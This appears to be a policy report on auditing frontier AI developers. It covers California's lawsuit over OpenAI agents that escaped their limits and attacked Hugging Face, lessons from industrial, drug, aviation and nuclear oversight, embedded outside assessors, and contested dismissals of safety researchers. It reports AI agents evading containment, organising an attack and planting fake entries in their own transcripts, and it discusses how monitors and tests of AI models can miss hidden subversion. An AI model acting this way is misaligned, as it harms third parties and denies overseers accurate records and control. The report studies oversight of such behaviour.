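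One shelved model doesn't show what share of dangerous models developers' tests catch, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many others it should have held back. It is also hard to generalise from this case because OpenAI made the decision two months after a notorious incident, while regulators and reporters were watching closely. A company under less scrutiny might have interpreted the same results differently.

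### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He argues that this violated the state's consumer protection law and created a public nuisance. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the conduct.

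OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident, including an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI's own technical report strongly supports part of the state's case, because it shows that staff saw agents getting around their limits weeks before the attack. It is harder to say whether OpenAI acted "knowingly", as the complaint alleges. Some employees knew about the earlier escapes, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible did not appreciate their significance. The complaint also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". After May and June, another escape was surely foreseeable, but it is less obvious that anyone should have expected hundreds of agents to organise an attack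 on another company. Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar failures, and AISI's experience supports his argument, but none of this explains why OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June.

The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many runs there were. OpenAI also searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour, so part of the count may reflect a thorough search, and a developer that had never looked would have a much lower count.

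Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter later that week, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but no court appears to have ruled on them by late November. The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with a little public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, while Pusateri says it has engaged constructively. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to obtain internal records on questions METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to examine, including why OpenAI did not stop after the warnings in May and June.

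## What self-testing and paid auditing have done in other industries

Frontier developers began testing their models for danger only a few years ago. Factories, drug companies, aircraft makers and nuclear power plants have checked themselves, or paid others to check them, for decades, so researchers have had time to find out how well it works. Critics of self-testing in AI often cite this record. Brundage and colleagues, for example, say that companies "grading their own homework" have a poor history in many industries.

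Another industry is a fair comparison with AI to the extent that its assessors have similar incentives, outsiders can check the assessors' accuracy equally well, and a failure does about as much harm to the company and the public. No industry matches AI on all of these. The famous cases are also a biased sample, because inquiries are held only when a certification system fails.

### Who picks the pollution auditor

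Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to get a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original rules, the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though an auditor couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

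Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
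- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73% were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The rechecks found that 59% were above it. The auditors had apparently invented figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

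Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, which greatly changed what a clean report was worth.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to rechecks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Chance that a "compliant" reading was false | 34% | 8% |

The last row follows from the paper's estimates if auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty. Under the old rules, auditors called 84.5% of readings compliant when only 55.7% were, so the chance is

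(84.5 − 55.7) / 84.5 ≈ 34%

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at once, and these firms reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. The new rules therefore worked by changing how firms reported, not by replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This suggests that whether a client can drop its assessor may matter more than the assessor's reputation for honesty.

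Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over a limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where the excess was under 50%.

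The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for much of the average difference, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, says that plants cut air and water pollution by 28%, but in the economists' paper the fall in air pollution is too small to distinguish from zero.

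Duflo and colleagues tested the rules as a package, so the experiment can't show which rule mattered most. They had reason to expect the rules to depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, paying auditors from a central fund doesn't stop the plant from shopping for a lenient one. If nobody rechecks the readings, an assigned auditor can still take a bribe. The readings auditors reported under the new rules jumped just as accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence that it worked, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors and could fade if the recheckers began colluding with the auditors.

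The reform proved practical. The researchers tentatively estimated that it cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now picks the auditors, so officials can't choose them either.

This is the strongest causal evidence on who should choose and pay an assessor. It supports the theory that assessors who depend on a client for work will bias their findings in the client's favor, and shows that the effect can be very large. But Gujarat's auditors were selling cheap, routine measurements in a market that everyone involved considered corrupt. Nothing public suggests that AI assessors invent their results, so the 80% figure can't be used to estimate how much a similar reform would improve AI testing.

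### Who pays for the drug trial

The evidence from medicine is much broader, but it shows causation less clearly because nobody has randomly assigned sponsors to trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review that Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

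| Feature of the study | Industry-sponsored relative to other | 95% interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on benefits favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | – |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | – |

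If 60% of independent trials favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of sponsored trials did. The difference matters, but it is too small to justify dismissing every sponsored result.

Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were no worse than others on the points reviewers usually check. The sponsored studies did not differ in how they assigned patients to groups or followed them up, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. A reviewer who checked only whether a study followed good procedure would therefore have missed whatever caused the difference in findings.

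Bias may not be the whole cause. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* lists four possible explanations from an earlier review. One is that companies choose to fund trials of drugs they already think are better. If they choose well, their trials should come out well even when everyone involved is honest. The other three are poor research, unequal doses of the drugs being compared, and companies' failure to publish many of their trials. The review found little evidence that sponsored research is poorly done, at least by the usual measures.

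The choice of comparison is a more promising explanation. A new drug can beat a placebo and still be worse than the drug doctors already use. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* examined 157 trials from three leading journals in 2018–2020. Industry-funded trials had positive results more often, and were more likely to compare the treatment with a placebo or with nothing. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it decides whether to compare a new model with the internet, its own previous model or a competitor's.

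Companies can also describe an ordinary result favourably. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* analysed animal experiments on statins, a class of heart drugs. The studies without industry funding found larger benefits, yet only 21 of 28 reached a conclusion that favoured the drug, compared with 18 of 19 industry-funded studies. With so few studies, chance could explain the gap in conclusions, but it fits the review's finding that conclusions agree less well with results when industry pays.

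*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 89.7% of the industry-sponsored trials with a full protocol (the trial's plan) available and 84.0% of those without one. That difference could easily be chance, and these figures don't show that an available protocol is enough to remove the sponsor's advantage. These were the most cited trials, and researchers may cite successes more often, so the high rates are weak evidence about trials in general.

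According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. That seems too strong, because the review rated its own evidence as moderate at best and could not rule out that companies back better drugs. It is safer to conclude that sponsors' studies produce more favourable results, and that checking their methods doesn't explain why.

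### What the FAA left to Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises aircraft manufacturers such as Boeing to have some of their own employees determine, on the agency's behalf, whether a design meets its rules. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this programme, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45, according to a September 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee.

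Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a wrong reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The FAA had delegated to Boeing much of the work of checking that the 737 MAX complied with FAA rules, eventually including approval of the safety assessment that covered the flight-control software MCAS. The FAA kept the decisions on final certification and on how much training pilots would need. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities from outside the United States, reported that extensive delegation doesn't in itself make aircraft unsafe, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for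 certifying it were adequate.

Part of the reason was that Boeing changed MCAS from its first design, which could move the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, to one that could move it by up to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

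Boeing's simulator tests of unwanted MCAS activation also left out the other cockpit warnings that a failed sensor would set off, the National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The House report says that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

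Boeing paid these employees, and their managers wanted the aircraft certified on time. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Oversight also failed on pilot training, where the FAA had kept the decision but still relied on Boeing for information. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. A regulator may therefore do little better by keeping a decision than by delegating it if it depends on the company for the facts.

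Any criticism of self-certification also has to account for aviation's excellent safety record. From March 2009 to the end of 2018, accidents on scheduled US passenger airlines killed one passenger, while the FAA was delegating heavily. The 737 MAX crashes are therefore better evidence of how delegation fails than of how often it fails. Congress kept the practice after the crashes, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and created penalties for managers who interfere with them.

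### Why nuclear operators inspect each other

Regular visits by outside inspectors are normal in several industries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. American nuclear operators also inspect each other, with good results.

US nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks to watch people work and compare what they see with the industry's best practice. The team includes experienced staff from other companies. INPO then grades the plant, and the companies' chief executives learn at a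 private meeting how their plants compare.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why the companies took this seriously. After Three Mile Island, they expected that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Under federal law, the owner of every reactor must also help pay if an accident's damage exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, and each reactor's share can now exceed $150 million. The companies' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. An inspector from another company therefore had good reason to want the plant to be safe, while Boeing's delegates worked for managers who had good reason to want the aircraft approved.

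Even so, peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints about the management to the company's board, and the top two executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

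The industry's record improved a great deal. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. It isn't clear how much of this was due to INPO, since the regulator also became stricter and operators gained experience. Peer inspection has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The hole had been growing for years, and neither INPO's teams nor the regulator's inspectors had caught it.

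INPO also keeps its detailed reports confidential. This probably makes plant staff more candid, but the public can't use the reports to judge whether a particular plant is safe. An AI version of INPO could make developers more careful without giving outsiders more evidence than they have now.

### How much of this applies to AI

| Industry | Can someone check the assessor's answer? | How soon do mistakes show? | How stable is the product? |
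|---|---|---|---|
| Factories in Gujarat | Yes, with the same instruments | Within weeks, if rechecked | Fairly stable |
| Drugs | Partly, with independent trials | Often years | The same drug for decades |
| Aircraft | Partly, through engineering review | After 17 months of service for the 737 MAX | Stable once certified, but not during design |
| Nuclear plants | Partly, from inspections and shutdown records | Months to years | The same reactor for decades |
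| Frontier AI | Only for some questions | Unknown for the gravest risks | New models every few months |

The biggest difference is probably that AI risk is harder to measure than pollution. In Gujarat, an auditor who reported 140 units of a pollutant where the recheck found 300 had made a large mistake or lied. Honest assessors of AI could disagree by far more than that, as METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol show, so a recheck can't easily identify a dishonest one. Paying assessors for accuracy would be harder still, because there is no agreed correct answer, and assessors might learn to predict the recheckers' opinions instead.

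AI also has no long accident record. Nuclear operators could count shutdowns, which are common enough to reveal a trend long before a meltdown. Counts of AI incidents can't be used this way because they depend too much on how hard each company looks for incidents. Without a reliable record, insurers can't tell which developers deserve lower premiums, and nobody can tell whether a favourable assessment predicts fewer accidents.

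AI products also change too quickly for occasional inspections. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An inspection every two years suits a reactor that will run for decades, but an AI developer would replace its models several times between visits. The 737 MAX is a closer match to AI than the other cases here, because an important part of its design changed during certification.

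AI developers face some of the pressure that kept INPO rigorous, since a catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on them all. But the developers compete directly, whereas most of INPO's members were monopolies in their own areas when it began, so a utility lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor. A developer that inspected a competitor might learn valuable secrets, and might gain customers if the competitor had to delay a release. Developers also don't have to help pay for each other's accidents. A joint body like the one that three large developers are planning would lack the pressures that made INPO work unless someone created them.

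Despite these differences, a developer that can't choose its assessor can't shop for a lenient one, even if the science is uncertain. Drawing lots would achieve less in AI than in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms to draw from, because only a handful of organisations can assess frontier models. An independent fund that matched assessors to developers could still stop a developer from dropping an assessor whose findings it disliked. But nobody has tested assignment without rechecks, since Gujarat used both.

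Rechecks could work in AI for matters of fact. A second team can establish how many attempts the first team made, which model version it used, whether the published score matches the transcripts, and whether the test environment was connected to the internet. If the team rechecks each assessment with probability 20%, as in Gujarat, the chance of checking at least one of k false reports is

1 − 0.8ᵏ

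If 20% of reports were rechecked at random, an assessor who falsified ten would have an 89% chance of a recheck on at least one of them, but an assessor who falsified only one would have a 20% chance. Gujarat's auditors filed enough readings for a low recheck rate to be a real threat. AI assessors publish only a few major reports a year, so a second team would probably have to recheck most of them to deter falsification.

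The drug studies suggest that an assessor should also choose what to test. If drug sponsors get better results mainly through what they compare and how they describe it, an outsider who only confirms that an AI developer ran its chosen test correctly will miss the problem. This fits what happened with GPT-6 Astra, which got a perfect score in OpenAI's test but not in the one AISI designed.

The most useful lesson from aviation is to reopen an assessment whenever the system changes in a way that could affect the result. An AI developer could list such changes in advance, such as new tools, a weaker filter or further training, and be required to tell the assessor whenever one occurs. Employees who test on the public's behalf also need protection from pressure by managers trying to meet a deadline, and a way to report directly to someone outside the company.

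Finally, an honest report has to have consequences. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were mainly those that faced severe penalties, and at Peach Bottom, years of accurate criticism achieved little until the regulator closed the plant. Better assessors would give the public better information about AI, but a developer may still release a model after a bad report if ignoring the report has no consequences.

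## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Most outside assessors have tested AI models from outside the company, by sending prompts, recording the answers and writing up what they find. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a few assessors work within the companies, with access to some internal systems and records. The value of this arrangement depends on what the assessors can see, whom they can talk to and what they can publish, and the two companies have agreed to very different terms.

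### What each degree of access can establish

An assessor with access only to the public product can set traps to test whether a model would secretly work against its developer. If the model falls into one, the assessor has definite evidence that it would. If it doesn't, the model may be trustworthy, but it may also have recognised the trap, or a filter may have blocked the behaviour.

Testing a version of the model without filters rules out the second explanation. Access to the model's raw reasoning helps assessors check the third, because a model that recognises a test sometimes writes that down. An assessor who can examine the model's internals (its weights and the activity inside it as it works) can also look for signs of recognition that the model doesn't write down.

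Training records can show where a behaviour came from. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did not examine the training, so they could not confirm OpenAI's account of what it had taught the agents. An assessor with access to live systems, internal records and staff can also find out whether the company would notice a model misbehaving and act on it. For example, prompting a model could not have revealed that OpenAI's staff had let a hacking test continue after the warning in June.

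The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside assessments, AEF-1, sets a lower bar. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), assessors must at least be able to put open-ended questions to a model, and should ideally have access to its internals. That minimum may be enough to test a chatbot, but not to judge how a company uses its own models. Charnock and colleagues found that most outside assessments had still tested models through an interface, without access to the developer's live systems.

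Deeper access makes an assessor more dependent on the developer. Assessors can usually publish results from testing the public product without permission, but before reading internal records they have to sign an agreement about what to keep secret.

### How much an auditor takes on trust

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far an auditor has to take the company's word.

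At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, checks more of the company's statements, and considers risk across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and covers more. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company about anything significant.

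Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice. They recommended it as a baseline for all frontier AI (defined as systems no more than a year behind the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and pilot audits to change that.

For example, an AAL-1 auditor examining logs might read transcripts that the company had selected. An AAL-2 auditor might search the company's records directly and interview the people who keep them. An AAL-4 auditor would need to verify that the records were complete and unaltered. This is harder in AI than in accounting because models as well as people may alter the records, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they put fake entries in their own transcripts.

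Even an AAL-2 audit therefore depends on the company being basically honest. That is reasonable to assume when the aim is to find mistakes the company also wants to find, but much less so when the aim is to check that it is keeping an expensive promise, such as one to slow down.

### What an embedded assessment involves

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get roughly the same access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. The assessors usually work in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions about how to arrange one of these assessments.

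| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, model alignment | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | The same access as comparable employees, with a specific reason for any refusal |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
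| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protections | All agreed in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
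| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if these fail |

Working inside a company has some practical benefits. Sensitive files can stay in the building, which makes it safer for the company to show them to an outsider. An assessor who finds something odd in a log can ask the engineer who wrote the code. An assessor with an existing agreement can also start work immediately after an incident, instead of waiting for an invitation as the Hugging Face investigators had to.

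Bringing in outside assessors also has drawbacks for the company. They may come across trade secrets by accident, they take up staff time, and their work may create a written record of the company's failings. Charnock and colleagues think that supervision, vetting and clear contracts can make these problems manageable, as they have in other industries.

So far the evidence comes from a few short trials. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers were accompanied on site, and the computers OpenAI gave them never left the premises. OpenAI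 received a full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose that it had done so, so readers cannot tell how much is missing.

These trials show that outsiders can find useful things in a few weeks, but not what a permanent assessor would find, or whether a company would stay as cooperative once the findings became embarrassing.

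### The September pledges and the autumn agreements

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He thought they were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

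Agreeing on contracts was harder than making the promises. Reuters reported that both companies sought significant control over what assessors could publish, to protect their trade secrets. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later Reuters story carried by NDTV, cites a person familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic had become more open.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes three tiers of access that the company is developing for its embedded evaluators. Assessors in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Assessors in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge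 in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and so far only METR has it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Transluce set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Much of what Apollo and OpenAI have published about the other agreements appears in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on the blog thezvi.

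| Assessor | Duration | Access | Contact with staff | Payment | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them like colleagues | None | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly |
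| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Six people with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Not stated | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | None | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
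| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | Approved researchers | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Model internals, especially during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Not stated | Publishes some findings as the work progresses |

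No results from these five arrangements seem to have appeared by early December. METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic came from separate work that had begun earlier. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team has to keep its work secret even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but gives up the comparisons between companies that helped make peer inspection of nuclear plants useful.

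Apollo has the most clearly defined task at OpenAI. It will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, so Apollo should assess the fourth before drawing conclusions from finding no subversion.

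Some of the restrictions could keep important findings from the public. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so under these terms a Transluce report on that prototype would have stayed private. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes to the committee, and it will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused. These protections are valuable and similar to those Charnock and colleagues recommend.

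Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong. But if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, and Apollo couldn't find the records, OpenAI could decline to confirm the claim. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined a request and how this limited its conclusions.

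Goodfire's work is aimed mainly at OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to industry-led testing with hired experts than to an outside check.

### How the agreements compare with the pledges

Anthropic's agreement with METR mostly fulfills Amodei's promise. The clearest exception is model architecture, which Anthropic withholds because assessors may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong need. Architecture can matter for safety because some designs might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. METR says it will describe the limits of its access, so readers should be able to see whether the lack of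 architectural details affected its assessment.

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, judging by what the assessors have said. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable to" that of an employee. In its announcement, OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is weaker than employee-like access. It also links the programme to the White House Accord it signed in September. Mowshowitz points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise, and sees this as a sign that the company is backing away from that promise. He still thinks the programme is good news, since OpenAI picked credible assessors and nobody forced it to.

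The scope is narrow too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had said that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. METR has the important freedom to set its own priorities within the selected training run, but it can't choose to examine a different run if it hears something worrying. METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, also rests on only a preliminary agreement.

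In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She says none of them can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for internal messages. She thinks interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots.

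Limiting assessors to a list of approved staff could make them less likely to learn of a flaw. Suppose 100 people work on a system and ten of them know about a serious flaw. An assessor who interviews ten people at random has a 67% chance of meeting at least one who knows. If OpenAI approves 30 people and only one of them knows, the chance falls to 33%. This could happen without any dishonesty, because a manager might choose senior people when mostly junior staff had noticed the flaw.

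Internal messages are useful for a similar reason. They show what people thought before they knew how things would turn out. One of the main questions in the Hugging Face case was who at OpenAI had understood the early warnings, and messages would be some of the best evidence of that.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

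This is a fair defence of starting small, since a first pilot is naturally limited, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027. But a lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI gave much less access than Anthropic gave METR a month earlier under the same conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum had also outlined some minimum conditions for embedded assessments by September. The critics therefore seem right that OpenAI has so far delivered less than it promised, though the 2027 assessment could change this.

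Mother Jones goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors investigate. Under a strict reading of that standard, METR's work at Anthropic isn't independent either, since Anthropic invited METR and can require redactions. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral. The magazine's complaint about uneven terms is stronger. OpenAI gave each assessor different access for a different length of time, so a favourable report from one is weak evidence of what another would have found with more access or time.

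Most of the four assessors' work, as OpenAI describes it, concerns whether models misbehave and whether monitors detect it. None of them seems to be mainly testing the barriers that are supposed to contain agents, even though Charnock and colleagues recommend such testing and those barriers failed in July.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's commitment to outside assessors was in doubt before it announced the programme. At the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators.

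The researchers say the stated reasons were a pretext. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside assessors and warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

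OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October (quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*), its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to embedding outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the Wall Street Journal's sources as saying the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

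Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was. Both accounts include contact with outside safety organisations, so the dispute is about whether the researchers passed on anything they shouldn't have, and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. Some evidence fits OpenAI's account. Korbak had posted publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, and that he was glad to be allowed to say so. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but it did not. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, dismissing three prominent safety researchers at once would make their colleagues more careful about talking to outsiders.

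This matters for embedded assessments because they depend on candid staff. An employee who knows that OpenAI recently dismissed people over contact with outsiders will probably want to be sure that a conversation is permitted. People on the approved list have that assurance, but everyone else has a reason to stay silent. METR's proposal to let assessors interview staff in private would help, as long as the company also stated in writing what employees may tell them.

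### Money and movement between jobs

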